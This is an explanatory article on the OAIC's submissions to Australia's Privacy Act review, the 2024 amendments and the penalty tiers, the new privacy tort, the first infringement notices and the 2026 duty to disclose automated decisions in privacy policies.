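# Australia's privacy regulator, the Privacy Act review and the 2024 privacy amendments

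## What did the regulator ask the Privacy Act review for?

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) is Australia's national regulator for privacy and freedom of information. It enforces the Privacy Act 1988, which governs how agencies and companies handle personal information. Most other intrusions on private life are left to other law. Angelene Falk was both Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner while the Attorney-General's Department reviewed the Act between 2020 and 2023. Carly Kind has been Privacy Commissioner since 2024.

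The Act centres on 13 Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), which cover personal information from collection to destruction. The agencies and organisations that must comply are called APP entities. APP 1 requires a public privacy policy, and APP 5 requires a notice to the individual about each collection. Under APP 3, an organisation may collect only what is reasonably necessary for its functions or activities. APP 6 limits later use and disclosure to the purpose of collection, unless the person consents or another exception applies. Other principles deal with security, overseas transfers, access and correction. The wording is deliberately general, so that what counts as a "reasonable step" can differ between a bank and a childcare centre.

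The Privacy Act exempts much of the private sector. When Parliament extended the Act to private organisations in 2000, it exempted most small businesses, defined as those with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less. Clyde & Co's *Small business exemption, consent, and cross-border transfers* (2023) explains that small businesses in riskier trades, such as health services, are still covered. A private employer is exempt when it acts as an employer and handles its own records of current or former staff. Registered political parties are exempt, as are the political activities of members of parliament and their affiliates. Media organisations are exempt for journalism if they have publicly committed to published privacy standards. Where an exemption applies, the individual has no remedy under the Act, and the exempt body generally has no duty to report a data breach.

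### The review and the government's response

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission finished an inquiry into digital platforms in 2019, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Government response to the Privacy Act Review Report* (2023) traces the review to that inquiry's recommendations. The department published an issues paper in October 2020, a discussion paper with detailed proposals in October 2021, and a final report with 116 proposals on 16 February 2023. About 500 written submissions followed, according to the government response.

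The OAIC made two long submissions to the review. The OAIC's *Privacy Act Review* (2020), dated 11 December, responds to the issues paper with 70 recommendations. The OAIC's *Privacy Act Review* (2021), dated 23 December, responds to the discussion paper proposal by proposal. Both cover penalties, a statutory tort, a direct right of action and automated decisions, but their other arguments depend on what they say about how organisations handle information, which organisations the Act covers and what counts as personal information.

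On 28 September 2023 the government sorted the department's proposals into three groups. iTnews, in *Gov stalls on some privacy reforms with conditional support*, counted 38 as agreed, 68 as agreed in principle and 10 as noted. The Australian Government's *Government Response* (2023) says the department would draft legislation for the agreed proposals, then consult the affected bodies before settling its form. For proposals agreed in principle, it commits the government only to discussing "whether and how" to implement them and analysing the costs to businesses and benefits to consumers. The noted proposals had no clear next step. Two of them aimed to protect de-identified data from attempts to work out whom it describes, and the government broadly shared that aim and said it would consider further how to achieve it.

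That sorting largely determined what went into the first tranche. MinterEllison, in *The long road to Australian privacy reform*, reported that legislation for the 38 agreed proposals would follow in 2024, while the department went on consulting about the 68. A proposal that still needed costing was therefore almost certain to miss the first bill, however well the review had argued for it. The figure of 38 also somewhat overstates what the government committed to. Gilbert + Tobin's *Federal Government offers modest response to Privacy Act Review* points out that some of the agreed proposals were only proposals to consult. For example, the government agreed only to further discussion of a criminal offence for malicious re-identification of anonymous data. The sorting did not decide everything, since the statutory tort went into the 2024 Act although the government had undertaken only to "explore"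 it in 2023.

The OAIC welcomed both documents. Falk called the report "an important milestone" in a February statement (OAIC 2023), and in another in September she urged that the reforms "proceed as a priority" (OAIC 2023). She had reason to, because some of her office's largest requests were in the group without a timetable.

### Why notice and consent fall short

The Act relies heavily on what the OAIC calls privacy self-management. An organisation explains what it will do with a person's information, and the person reads the explanation and decides whether to go ahead. The OAIC argued that individuals cannot do what this method requires of them, but it never proposed abolishing the method.

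Notices are the weaker half of notice and consent. Short notices leave out consequences that matter, and full ones are too long and technical for most people to read. Better drafting can improve a single notice, but there would still be too many, and nobody can engage seriously with every organisation that wants their data. In a 2020 survey for the OAIC, 69% of Australians said they did not read privacy policies on websites, most often because of length, and only 37% felt confident that they understood the policies they did read. These answers are self-reported, and the survey was done for a regulator that had a position to argue for. A separate survey by the Consumer Policy Research Centre points to a problem that plainer language could not fix. Of consumers who had read the policies, 69% had accepted terms that made them uncomfortable, and three quarters of those said the main reason was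 that they could not get the product otherwise.

Consent has the same problem. Large platforms often offer all-or-nothing terms, and refusing them can mean giving up much of social life. A person who agrees to share one piece of data cannot know what the company will later infer from it or combine it with. People also give too much weight to immediate benefits over distant risks, and some companies design their screens to exploit this. The OAIC also raised a problem that individual choice cannot solve even in principle: one person's decision can affect others, as happens when campaigns use personal data to manipulate political processes.

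The OAIC advised against requiring consent more often. If consent became the normal basis for handling information, a company would need informed, voluntary, current and specific agreement before it gave its records to an accountant. People would face even more requests and give each one less thought. The OAIC wanted the law to reserve consent for high-risk situations and to define it strictly as a clear affirmative act. In all other situations, it wanted the burden of protecting privacy to fall on someone other than the individual.

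### The fair and reasonable test

The organisation was the natural candidate because it knows its own data flows, but the APPs impose few duties on it in this respect. They already require collection by fair and lawful means, but that rule covers only how information is collected, prohibiting methods such as deception or intimidation, and does not apply to use or disclosure. APP 6 limits use and disclosure by reference to a purpose that the organisation itself defines.

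The OAIC illustrated the gap with a mobile torch app that secretly collected personal information, including location, and shared it with advertisers. The secret collection may have breached APP 3, but the sale was harder to challenge under APP 6 because the company had collected the data to sell it to advertisers. By similar reasoning, a company could quite possibly use personal information to aim gambling advertisements at vulnerable people, or publish someone's photograph and address so that others could target them, without breaching the principles.

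Recommendation 37 of the 2020 submission would have closed the gap by adding one sentence to APP 3 and a matching one to APP 6. Any collection, use or disclosure would have to be "fair and reasonable in the circumstances, even if an individual consents". The company behind the torch app would therefore have to justify taking location data for a product that only needs to switch on a light, even if the user had tapped "I agree".

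By December 2021 the department had put a version of the test into its discussion paper, and the OAIC's second submission dealt mainly with how it should operate. The OAIC now called it "a new keystone of the Privacy Act". In 2020 it had sketched four considerations for judging fairness, borrowed largely from privacy law in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In 2021 it recommended eight:

- whether the individual would reasonably expect the handling
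- the kinds, sensitivity and amount of information
- the foreseeable risk of unjustified harm
- whether the organisation reasonably needs the information for its functions
- whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits
- the best interests of the child, where the information is a child's
- whether the handling is lawful
- any foreseeable effect on the public interest in privacy

The department had suggested the first six, along with transparency. The OAIC added the last two and removed transparency, arguing that telling people about an unfair practice does not make it fair. It included the public interest because mass profiling can damage a group or a whole society, for example by spreading disinformation, even when the harm to each person is slight.

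The eight factors would guide a single overall judgment and none would be mandatory, so the OAIC wanted the test to apply alongside the main limits in APPs 3 and 6, not replace them. An organisation reusing data for a second purpose would have to act fairly and also show, under the existing exception, that the new purpose was related to the original one and within the person's reasonable expectations. The new test would absorb only the "fair and lawful means" rule. Consent would remain relevant as evidence of fairness, but an organisation could not use it to "consent out" of the duty. The OAIC pointed to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which consent is one lawful ground for processing data, but the processing must be fair whatever the ground.

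Businesses could object that "fair and reasonable" is vague and that they cannot know in advance how a regulator will interpret it. The OAIC replied that both words have a long history in law, that the listed factors would give them a privacy meaning, and that guidance, determinations and court judgments would fill in the rest over time. That is a fair description of how broad standards develop, but it doesn't give the first companies to face one much certainty. In 2020 the OAIC also predicted that the test would be a heavy burden only for the small number of entities whose practices fall short of it. The OAIC had first asked for power to develop binding codes on its own initiative, but in 2021 it accepted that it would do so at the direction, or with the approval, of the Attorney-General.

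Falk made the case publicly in a January 2022 statement that compared the duty to product safety (OAIC, 2022). People do not inspect an appliance's wiring before they buy it, and on this view they should not have to audit a company's data practices either. The comparison is apt in placing the burden on the company, but the duty offers less certainty than a safety standard, which usually tells a manufacturer exactly what to do.

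The department kept the test in its 2023 report. Chambers and Partners' *Privacy Act Review Report key points and what it means for business* describes it as an objective test that covers purposes and impacts as well as means. JD Supra's *Re-defining the basics* confirms that it would apply regardless of what the individual had consented to. The review therefore accepted the OAIC's central request, but the 2024 Act did not include the test.

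In 2020 the OAIC conceded that a fairness duty alone was unlikely to settle whether business models built on mass data collection are acceptable, so it also asked for outright bans on some practices, including profiling children and scraping personal information from online platforms. The review was more cautious about such bans. *Proposed privacy reforms could help Australia play catch up with other nations*, a critique in The Conversation, praised the fairness requirement but found that the review's proposals on targeted advertising largely accepted the status quo.

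### The exemptions

The OAIC asked the review to remove, each after a transition period, the exemptions for small businesses, employee records and political parties, because a duty of fairness does not protect people whose information is held by an exempt body.

Small business was the largest gap in the Act's coverage by number of businesses. Firms under the turnover threshold made up 95.2% of the 2,375,753 businesses trading in June 2019. That share slightly overstates the gap because it includes small firms that the Act already covers, and it doesn't measure how much data businesses hold. In one matter from the OAIC's case files, a small business disclosed the personal information of someone in a family violence dispute to the offender, and the person feared for their safety. The OAIC could not investigate that matter at all. In another, a small technology provider suffered a data breach,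 destroyed the evidence and refused to cooperate. The OAIC argued that turnover is a poor guide to the harm a business can do with the personal information it holds.

The regulator also argued against the small business exemption on trade grounds. No comparable country has such an exemption, and it has been one of the main obstacles to an "adequacy" decision from the European Commission, which would let personal data flow from Europe to Australia without further safeguards. Some of the regulator's other evidence was weaker. In 2021 it cited a finding that 56% of cyber security incidents hit small businesses, but the source defined small businesses as those with fewer than 1,000 employees, many of which have a turnover far above the exemption's A$3 million limit.

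Small business groups objected to the cost. In 2020 the OAIC largely rejected the premise that privacy and cost conflict, and described data protection as a vital part of doing business. A year later it acknowledged "some compliance costs" but said that general principles let a firm scale its effort to its risks. If the small business exemption survived, the OAIC wanted the Act at least to cover small businesses that hold any sensitive information, hold information on large numbers of people or engage in high-risk practices, and to close a loophole that lets a business trade in personal information without any duties under the Act as long as the individuals consent.

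Both positions influenced the outcome. The department proposed abolishing the small business exemption, but only once certain conditions had been met, according to IAPP's *Australian privacy reform moves forward with new government report*. The Australian Government agreed in principle, but put consultation with small businesses first. In the shorter term, it also agreed in principle to end the exemption for small firms that trade in personal information or collect biometric data for uses such as facial recognition. This is close to the OAIC's fallback position.

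The OAIC argued that privacy law should treat employee records consistently across the public and private sectors. Public servants have privacy rights in their personnel files and private-sector workers mostly do not, although employers hold health information and other sensitive material about both. Parliament had left the matter to workplace law, but the record-keeping rules there exist mainly to make sure that people are paid correctly. The OAIC described a case in which someone stole an employee's information from an office and used it for identity fraud, and the OAIC could not ask whether the employer had kept the file secure. Employers worried about workplace investigations and performance management. The OAIC made a partial concession in its second submission, suggesting that some principles might need extra exceptions, for instance for references given in confidence. According to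 JD Supra's summary, the review's report allowed for either removing or modifying the employee records exemption. The Attorney-General's Department later held further consultations on private-sector employees.

The OAIC's clearest defeat was over the political exemption, which it had opposed from the start. By 2020 it could point to campaigns that build detailed profiles of voters. Defenders of the exemption rely on the freedom of political communication that the High Court finds implied in the Constitution. The OAIC replied that data protection laws elsewhere had not stopped parties from doing their work, and in 2021 it proposed a clause under which the Act would not apply wherever it would infringe that freedom. The government was not persuaded, and the ten proposals it noted but did not accept dealt mainly with political exemptions and de-identified information, according to Piper Alderman's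 *Federal Government outlines its vision for reforming Australia's privacy law*.

The OAIC changed its position on the journalism exemption more than on any other. In 2020 it wanted to keep the exemption and make the media's own privacy standards easier to enforce. In 2021 it asked Parliament to limit the exemption to journalism in the public interest and to make media organisations keep personal information secure. The government agreed to a proposal requiring media organisations to be subject to adequate privacy standards, which is closer to what the OAIC wanted in 2020 than to what it asked for in 2021.

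### What counts as personal information

The OAIC asked Parliament to amend the Act to protect information that "relates to" an identifiable individual, rather than information "about" one. The GDPR and Australia's consumer data scheme both use "relates to". In *Privacy Commissioner v Telstra Corporation* (2017), often called the Grubb case, the Full Federal Court held that information is "about" an individual only if the individual is a subject matter of it. The court did not decide whether the telephone metadata in dispute met this test, but the OAIC found that the ruling left organisations unsure whether the Act covered technical data such as IP addresses and device identifiers.

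It also wanted the definition to state that it covers information an organisation has inferred. For example, a company might deduce a customer's sexual orientation or state of health from browsing habits, without collecting that fact from anyone. The OAIC believed the existing definition, which includes opinions, already covered such deductions, so it presented the change as a clarification.

The department adopted the core of this but changed some details. Proposal 4.1, which auDA's *Submission to the Attorney-General's Department* quotes, would change "about" to "relates to" but exclude connections that are "too tenuous or remote". The OAIC had wanted examples of technical data in the explanatory memorandum so that the Act would not become outdated, but the department proposed to put lists in the Act itself. In both submissions, the OAIC had also asked to replace "de-identified" with the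 stricter term "anonymised". The discussion paper supported that change, but the final report went back to de-identification and proposed to define it as dependent on context. The Australian Government agreed in principle to the new definition, the lists and the treatment of inferred information.

The government's view of when a person is identifiable went further than the regulator's first submission. Advertisers can often single out a device or browser, and treat its user differently, without learning the user's name. The OAIC raised this in 2020 but thought the resulting harms might lie partly beyond privacy law. In 2023 the government took the position that a person may be reasonably identifiable if an organisation can distinguish them from everyone else, even when it does not know who they are.

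## What can the regulator and individuals now do about a breach of privacy?

Before the reforms, the OAIC had few ways to punish a breach of the Privacy Act. It could investigate, try to settle a complaint, accept a company's formal undertaking or make a determination ordering the company to change its conduct. It could ask a court for a financial penalty only in the most serious cases. The OAIC (2020) told the review that it needed a credible deterrent, so that companies would not treat breaches as a cost of doing business.

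The OAIC asked for civil penalties for any "interference with privacy", the Act's term for a breach of the APPs or related rules that affects an individual's information. Seriousness and repetition would then guide its decision to sue, instead of determining whether it could. For lesser misconduct, it wanted infringement notices, which are fines a regulator issues without going to court. It also wanted search and seizure powers. It often had to choose between a penalty and an order to change conduct, so it wanted courts to be able to impose both. Both of its submissions supported a statutory tort, a right for individuals to sue over serious invasions of privacy.

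Much of this was in the bill the government introduced in September 2024. The Senate sent the bill to committee on 19 September, with a reporting date of 14 November (Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024 [Provisions]* (2024)). The OAIC called the bill "an important first step" in its submission, *Inquiry into the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024 provisions*, and welcomed the government's promise to consult on a second tranche. Parliament passed the bill in late November. The Act commenced on 10 December 2024, but the tort started on 10 June 2025 and the duty to disclose automated decisions starts on 10 December 2026. The Act also created criminal offences for doxxing, which is publishing someone's personal details to menace or harass them.

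The Act also requires the OAIC to write a Children's Online Privacy Code, which will set out how social media and other online services that children are likely to use must apply the APPs. The Association of Corporate Counsel gives December 2026 as the deadline for finalising it.

### Three levels of civil penalty

The amended Act has three levels of civil penalty. At every level, the OAIC can bring a case, and a federal court decides whether to impose a penalty and how large it should be. At the lowest level, the OAIC can issue an infringement notice instead of going to court.

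| Provision | Conduct | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 13G | Serious interference with privacy | A$2.5 million | The greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained or, if the court cannot determine the benefit, 30% of adjusted turnover |
| Section 13H | Any interference with privacy | A$728,000 | A$3.64 million |
| Section 13K | Specified breaches, mostly administrative | A$72,800 | A$364,000 |

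Parliament had already raised the highest maximum penalty to these figures in 2022. The 2024 Act gave courts more guidance on what "serious" means. The consolidated *Privacy Act 1988* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2025) lists matters a court may consider, including the sensitivity of the information, the number of people affected, whether any of them is a child, and whether the organisation's failure to set up proper systems contributed to the breach.

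The new middle level gives the OAIC the general penalty it had asked for. It also makes a case at the top level less risky to bring. If the court finds an interference with privacy but is not satisfied that it was serious, it can impose a penalty under section 13H instead of dismissing the claim.

Section 13K covers a short list of breaches that are easy to prove. An organisation can breach it by having no privacy policy, leaving required content out of the policy, failing to offer a simple way to opt out of direct marketing, or sending the OAIC an incomplete statement about a data breach. The list leaves out the main limits on collection and use, and the duty to keep information secure. In 2020 the OAIC suggested that an infringement notice might suit a large breach of non-sensitive data, or a company's failure to tell people about a breach promptly, but it must still go to court for either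 of those.

### Why sources give different figures for the lowest level

Published accounts give the maximum penalty at the lowest level as either A$66,000 or A$330,000. Both figures come from the Act, but they measure different things and are now out of date.

Australian federal law usually sets fines in penalty units, so that Parliament can raise them all at once. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026), a unit was worth A$330 from November 2024 and has been worth A$364 since 1 July 2026. Section 13K sets a maximum of 200 units, which came to A$66,000 at the old value. Lawyers Worldwide's *First Australian privacy penalty* (2025) explains that a general rule multiplies the maximum by five for companies where a provision sets no separate maximum for them. The most a company could be ordered to pay for one contravention was therefore A$330,000 at the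 old value, and is A$364,000 at the new one.

The penalty under an infringement notice is much smaller. The OAIC's *Chapter 8 Infringement notices*, guidance from October 2026, sets the amount for a single contravention at 12 penalty units (A$4,368 at the current value) for an individual, 60 (A$21,840) for most companies and 200 (A$72,800) for a listed company. The guidance prints the last figure as A$72,000, apparently by mistake. Clyde & Co's *Cyber and privacy law update* (2025) describes infringement notices of up to A$330,000 for corporations, which confuses the notice with the court's maximum. The OAIC's publicity usually mentions A$66,000, which is correct for a listed company at the old unit value but more than three times what an unlisted car dealership would have faced.

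### Notices, searches and inquiries

The OAIC can issue an infringement notice if it believes on reasonable grounds that a contravention has occurred. It must do so within 12 months of the contravention, and for a section 13K breach it need not contact the organisation first. The recipient usually has 28 days to pay. Payment ends the matter without an admission of guilt, and the OAIC can no longer sue over that contravention. A recipient can refuse to pay, but then risks a court case with a higher maximum penalty. The OAIC can also issue these notices to people who withhold information it has formally demanded, a power it also requested in 2020.

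A compliance notice sets out what an organisation must do to fix a breach, or avoid repeating it, and by when. It carries no fine at first, but an organisation that ignores it may receive an infringement notice or face civil penalty proceedings. The OAIC must choose between a compliance notice and an infringement notice for any one contravention, because it cannot issue a compliance notice if it has already issued an infringement notice and not withdrawn it. A compliance notice seems better where the main aim is to correct a privacy policy, and an infringement notice where the OAIC wants to deter others.

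Neither kind of notice helps much when the facts are complicated or a company is hiding them. The OAIC could already enter premises with consent or a warrant and inspect documents, but in 2020 it said it needed stronger investigative powers to build cases that met the courts' standards of evidence. The 2024 Act added search and seizure powers under warrant, according to DataGuidance (2024).

The OAIC can also now hold public inquiries into privacy matters, which lets it examine a practice across an industry without first accusing a particular company. It can invite submissions and need not follow the rules of evidence. But the IAPP notes that the minister must approve or direct each inquiry, so the regulator cannot begin one that the government opposes.

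### The 2026 sweep and the first notices

The OAIC first used its notice powers after a review of privacy policies, which it called a compliance sweep. In December 2025, the OAIC announced in *Privacy compliance sweep to put privacy policies under the spotlight* that it would examine about 60 businesses from the first week of January. The sweep covered six sectors that collect information in person, often including identity documents: rental and property, pharmacies, licensed venues, car rental, car dealerships, and pawnbrokers and second-hand dealers. Kind argued that customers asked for information in person rarely know enough to make a decision, as when a real estate agent asks for a phone number at an open house.

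Staff compared each privacy policy with APP 1.4, which lists what a policy must contain. The OAIC picked businesses partly by size and location, and paid particular attention to high-profile and high-risk ones, including some with earlier data breaches. Neely (2026), in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*, reports that Kind found non-compliance in a significant proportion of them. Because the OAIC deliberately looked for risk, that proportion is weak evidence about Australian businesses in general. Crotty (2026), in *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny*, reports that common problems included inadequate explanations of how businesses collected information in person.

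On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced that it had issued infringement and compliance notices for the first time, almost two years after Parliament created them. Crotty links the notices to the sweep and says they went to businesses the OAIC found in breach. Penalties are calculated using the penalty unit in force when the contravention occurred, so for a defect in a policy before July 2026, an unlisted company would pay A$19,800 per notice and a listed company A$66,000.

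These are modest sums. The sweep was also limited because most people do not read privacy policies, as the OAIC had told the review, and a complete policy may still describe unfair practices. A better justification for the sweep is that a policy commits a company to a public account of its practices, which the OAIC can later compare with its conduct. Kind told the IAPP she wanted to show that her office was "willing and able to take strong and swift action".

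### The Australian Clinical Labs penalty

In October 2025 the Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, to pay A$5.8 million, the first civil penalty under the Privacy Act and the largest sanction so far. The penalty did not rely on the 2024 Act. The case concerned a cyberattack in early 2022 on Medlab, a business the company had recently acquired. Lawyers Worldwide lists weak user authentication, an unsupported server operating system and a lack of file encryption among the security failings. The court also considered whether the company had properly assessed the attack and reported it to the OAIC in time, according to Barry Nilsson's *Penalties awarded for breach of the Privacy Act* (2025).

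The court applied the law as it stood in 2022. Hall & Wilcox's *Privacy penalties* puts the maximum for a company then at A$2.2 million per contravention, so the total could be higher. A company that did the same today would risk a penalty of A$50 million or more for a serious interference with privacy. The OAIC would still have to prove its case in court, because poor security is not among the breaches for which it can issue a notice.

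### Can the OAIC afford to use its powers?

A common objection to the reforms is that new powers achieve little if the regulator lacks the money to use them. The OAIC made a similar point in 2020, when it called court enforcement costly and resource intensive. It contrasted its position with that of the United Kingdom's privacy regulator, which gets funding from a fee that organisations pay.

When it published its annual report for 2025–26 in October, the OAIC (2026) described growing demand from people exercising their privacy and information access rights. A few days later, the OAIC (2026) reported that data breach notifications were still rising, including those for large-scale breaches. The office had asked Parliament to let it choose which complaints to investigate, but its *Privacy Regulatory Action Policy* still describes a duty to investigate complaints that meet the conditions in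 the Act, unless a specific ground for declining applies.

Difficult cases also take years. The OAIC filed its claim against Australian Clinical Labs in November 2023, well over a year after the attack, and the judgment came almost two years later. A June 2026 decision against the telecommunications company Optus ended an investigation begun in 2021 (So, 2026, *Optus found to have violated individuals’ privacy in White Pages listing*). Lack of money may not be the only reason for such delays, since companies contest claims and courts set their own timetables. Rising demand alone does not prove that the OAIC is short of funds, because demand would have to be compared with its budget and staffing.

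Tight funding limits some of the OAIC's powers more than others. Even on a limited budget, the OAIC can check many privacy policies against a list and issue notices. But a search under warrant or a contested trial is expensive, and the OAIC's policy lists cost and time among the factors in deciding whether to act. The OAIC will therefore probably act often on defective documents and much less on harmful but complicated uses of data.

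### What an individual can do

A person whose information an organisation has mishandled can complain to the OAIC, which must try to conciliate if it thinks a settlement is reasonably possible. If conciliation fails, the OAIC can make a determination that includes compensation. The 2024 Act also lets a court order compensation for people who have suffered loss once it finds that an organisation has breached a civil penalty provision, but the OAIC has to bring the penalty case first.

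The statutory tort gives individuals a claim of their own. It is separate from the APPs, and so it also applies to many defendants that the APPs do not cover, including private individuals. Small businesses and employers have no general exemption from it. Under Schedule 2 to the Privacy Act, a plaintiff must establish five things:

- the defendant intruded on the plaintiff's seclusion or misused information relating to the plaintiff
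- a person in the plaintiff's position would have had a reasonable expectation of privacy in all the circumstances
- the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly
- the invasion was serious
- the public interest in the plaintiff's privacy outweighed any competing public interest

Intrusion on seclusion includes physically entering someone's private space, or watching or recording their private activities, even if no information becomes public. Misuse of information includes collecting, using or disclosing it, whether or not it is true. A court judging what privacy the plaintiff could expect may consider the place, the technology used, the plaintiff's age and occupation, and whether the plaintiff had sought publicity. A person filmed by a hidden camera in a bedroom would therefore have a much easier case than a celebrity photographed in a busy street.

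The seriousness of an invasion of privacy depends partly on how much offence, distress or harm to dignity it would probably cause an ordinary person, and partly on whether the defendant acted from malice. The plaintiff does not have to prove financial loss. If the defendant raises a competing public interest, such as freedom of expression, open justice or national security, the plaintiff must persuade the court that privacy matters more in that case. Consent and legal authority are among the defences.

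The fault requirement excludes the most common complaint about large organisations, which is that they were careless. Suppose a retailer forgets to update a server and a hacker steals its customer records. The hacker has intentionally invaded the customers' privacy, but customers will rarely be able to find and sue the hacker. They cannot use the tort against the retailer if it was merely negligent. To be reckless, a defendant must have known of a substantial risk and taken it without justification. Managers who knew that a flaw exposed customer records and chose to leave it open might meet that standard. Most victims of a data breach will still depend on the OAIC, unless Parliament enacts the separate direct right of action that the review proposed.

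For this reason, MinterEllison's *Beyond compliance* may overstate the tort's threat to companies when it warns of class actions and exemplary damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff. Courts can award exemplary damages only in exceptional circumstances. The Act also caps them, together with damages for distress and other non-economic loss, at A$478,550 or the equivalent maximum in defamation law, whichever is greater. The cap does not cover financial loss. A court can also grant an injunction or order an apology, which may matter more to the plaintiff than money. An adult must normally sue within a year of learning of the invasion, and no later than three years after it happened.

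The OAIC can intervene in these tort cases or assist as a neutral adviser if the court permits, but it does not decide them or sue on a plaintiff's behalf.

### The first claims and the journalism exemption

In *Kurraba Group v Williams* (2025), an early decision on the tort, the District Court of New South Wales granted a temporary injunction against a man accused of running a hostile campaign against a property developer and one of its executives. Only the executive could rely on the tort, because it protects individuals and not companies. The decision shows that courts will use the tort to stop a continuing invasion of privacy, but it is weak authority on what a plaintiff must prove at trial, because a temporary order requires an arguable case rather than a proven one.

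*Groth v Herald and Weekly Times*, a Federal Court claim from the same year, raised the more contentious issue of the exemption for journalists. Brittany Groth sued over articles in the *Herald Sun* about how her relationship with her husband, the Victorian politician Sam Groth, began. The tort does not apply to journalists, or to those who employ or assist them, when they collect, prepare or publish journalistic material. To qualify for the exemption, a journalist must work in a professional capacity and be subject to professional standards or a code of practice. The Act also exempts intelligence and law enforcement bodies, people under 18, and government agencies that perform their functions in good faith.

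The dispute over the journalism exemption is about whether the media need it when the tort already has a public-interest test. The Australian Law Reform Commission, whose 2014 report supplied the model for the tort, thought such a test could protect legitimate reporting without a separate exemption. The exemption Parliament enacted applies if the material and the journalist qualify, whether or not the story served the public. Someone with no public role may therefore have no claim over an intrusive article that a court would have found unjustified. Media organisations reply that the cost of defending a case at trial can deter a newsroom from publishing a story, even if it would have won. That risk is real, especially for small publishers, but without a public-interest test the exemption protects gossip as fully as investigative reporting.

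## What must organisations disclose about automated decisions?

From 10 December 2026, an APP entity that uses software to make important decisions about people, or to help its staff make them, must explain this in its privacy policy. The 2024 Act created this duty by adding APPs 1.7 to 1.9 to the first privacy principle. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, expected this duty to affect most regulated organisations more than any other change in the Act. An organisation that leaves out the required information risks an infringement notice, as it does for other gaps in its policy.

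### When the duty applies

The duty applies only where a decision meets all three conditions in APP 1.7. First, the organisation must have arranged for a computer program to make the decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The explanatory memorandum, the government's commentary on the bill, says a program's contribution is substantial if it is a key factor in a person's decision, and direct if it has a direct connection with that decision.

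Almost any software can count as a computer program, including a fixed set of rules or a spreadsheet. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) gives the example of a domestic violence hotline that uses a Microsoft Excel formula to score callers. Staff rely on the scores to decide whom to answer first. Because the formula is a key factor in that decision, it meets the condition of being substantially and directly related to it. A formula that only works out a caller's age from a date of birth may be directly related to the decision, but not substantially.

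The words "arranged for" place the duty on the organisation that uses the program, even if another company built it. The OAIC's guidance *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, reissued in September, gives the example of a tax authority that uses outside software to approve or reject refunds. The authority must make the disclosure. A developer that hosts such software for others, but does not use it to make its own decisions, may merely be operating it.

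The decision must also be one that "could reasonably be expected to significantly affect" a person's rights or interests. APP 1.9 gives three examples: granting or refusing a benefit under legislation, affecting someone's rights under a contract, and affecting access to a significant service or support. Favourable and unfavourable decisions both count, as does a failure to decide. The effect can depend on who the person is. When a rideshare company's software suspends an account, most customers suffer only minor inconvenience, but someone who relies on the service to reach medical appointments may suffer serious harm. A company usually writes one policy for all its customers, so it has to consider the people a decision could hurt most.

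Finally, the program must use personal information about the person the decision affects. Software that ranks applicants for a flat would meet this condition, but software that suggests a rent for the flat based on other rents in the suburb would not.

The duty applies to existing systems as well as new ones. Gilbert + Tobin explain that it covers decisions made after the start date, even if the organisation collected the information, or the program began using it, before then.

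### What the policy must contain

Under APP 1.8, the privacy policy must set out:

- the kinds of personal information that the programs use
- the kinds of decisions that the programs make on their own
- the kinds of decisions for which a program does something substantially and directly related to making the decision

An organisation can describe similar systems together. For example, a company with several programs for detecting fraud and scams could cover them in one passage, list the identity, location and biometric data they use, and explain that the programs can block access to an account. The OAIC expects organisations to use plain language and clearly mention sensitive material such as health information.

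HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that organisations do not generally have to disclose source code or explain exactly how an algorithm works in their privacy policies. They can also withhold commercial-in-confidence information, but the OAIC reads that exclusion narrowly, so a company cannot hide its use of a program just because the program is valuable to its business.

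### An invented example: scoring rental applicants

Suppose a large letting agency covered by the Privacy Act receives 60 applications for a flat. The agency has bought software that scores each applicant out of 100, based on income, employment history, past tenancies and references. An agent opens the ten highest-scoring applications and chooses a tenant from them.

Another company built the software, but the agency arranged for it to score the applications. The score determines which applications the agent reads, so it is a key factor in the choice and directly connected with it. The OAIC lists access to housing among the interests that are generally significant enough to count. The software also uses each applicant's own details. The agency therefore has to disclose the scoring.

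It is less obvious which kind of decision this is. The agent chose the successful tenant with help from the software. But nobody opened the other 50 applications, so the software arguably rejected those applicants on its own. A careful policy would cover both:

> We use software to score rental applications. It uses information about your income, employment history, past tenancies and references. The software alone rejects applications with lower scores. Our staff use the scores to choose a tenant from the remaining applications.

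A rejected applicant who reads this policy learns that the agency scores applications and roughly what information it uses. She does not learn her score, how close she came to the top ten, whether a gap in her employment counted against her, or whether the software confused her with another tenant. The agency does not have to tell her that software rejected her, or have a person review the decision.

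She can use the Act's existing access principle to request the information the agency holds about her, which may include the score. But an organisation can refuse access if granting it would reveal evaluative information connected with a commercially sensitive decision-making process.

Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) reports that the OAIC sees the disclosure as a way to help people use their rights under other laws, including anti-discrimination law. That could be difficult for job applicants. Software that marks down employment gaps might disadvantage women who have taken time off to care for children. Applicants would learn from the privacy policy that employment history mattered, but not how much or whom the software tended to reject.

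### What became of the right to an explanation

The OAIC raised automated decisions in its submissions to the Privacy Act review, and again in an August 2023 submission to the government's consultation on safe and responsible AI. The OAIC (2023) argued for strengthening existing laws, including the Privacy Act, before considering a separate regime for AI. It cited its own survey, in which 54% of Australians were uncomfortable with government agencies using AI to make decisions about them, and 61% were uncomfortable with companies doing so. Most respondents also thought AI should be used this way only if people have a right to request information about how the decisions are made.

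In addition to transparency, the OAIC again supported the fair and reasonable test. For example, a bank's AI model might infer something unexpected about a loan applicant from their application. The OAIC suggested that using the inference to decide the application could be unfair, particularly if the applicant did not expect it.

The review made three proposals on automated decisions, and the government agreed to all three in 2023. Under proposal 19.1, privacy policies would set out the types of personal information used in substantially automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Under proposal 19.2, the Act would include indicators of which decisions have such an effect, and the OAIC would add guidance. Proposal 19.3 would have given individuals a right to request meaningful information about how these decisions are made.

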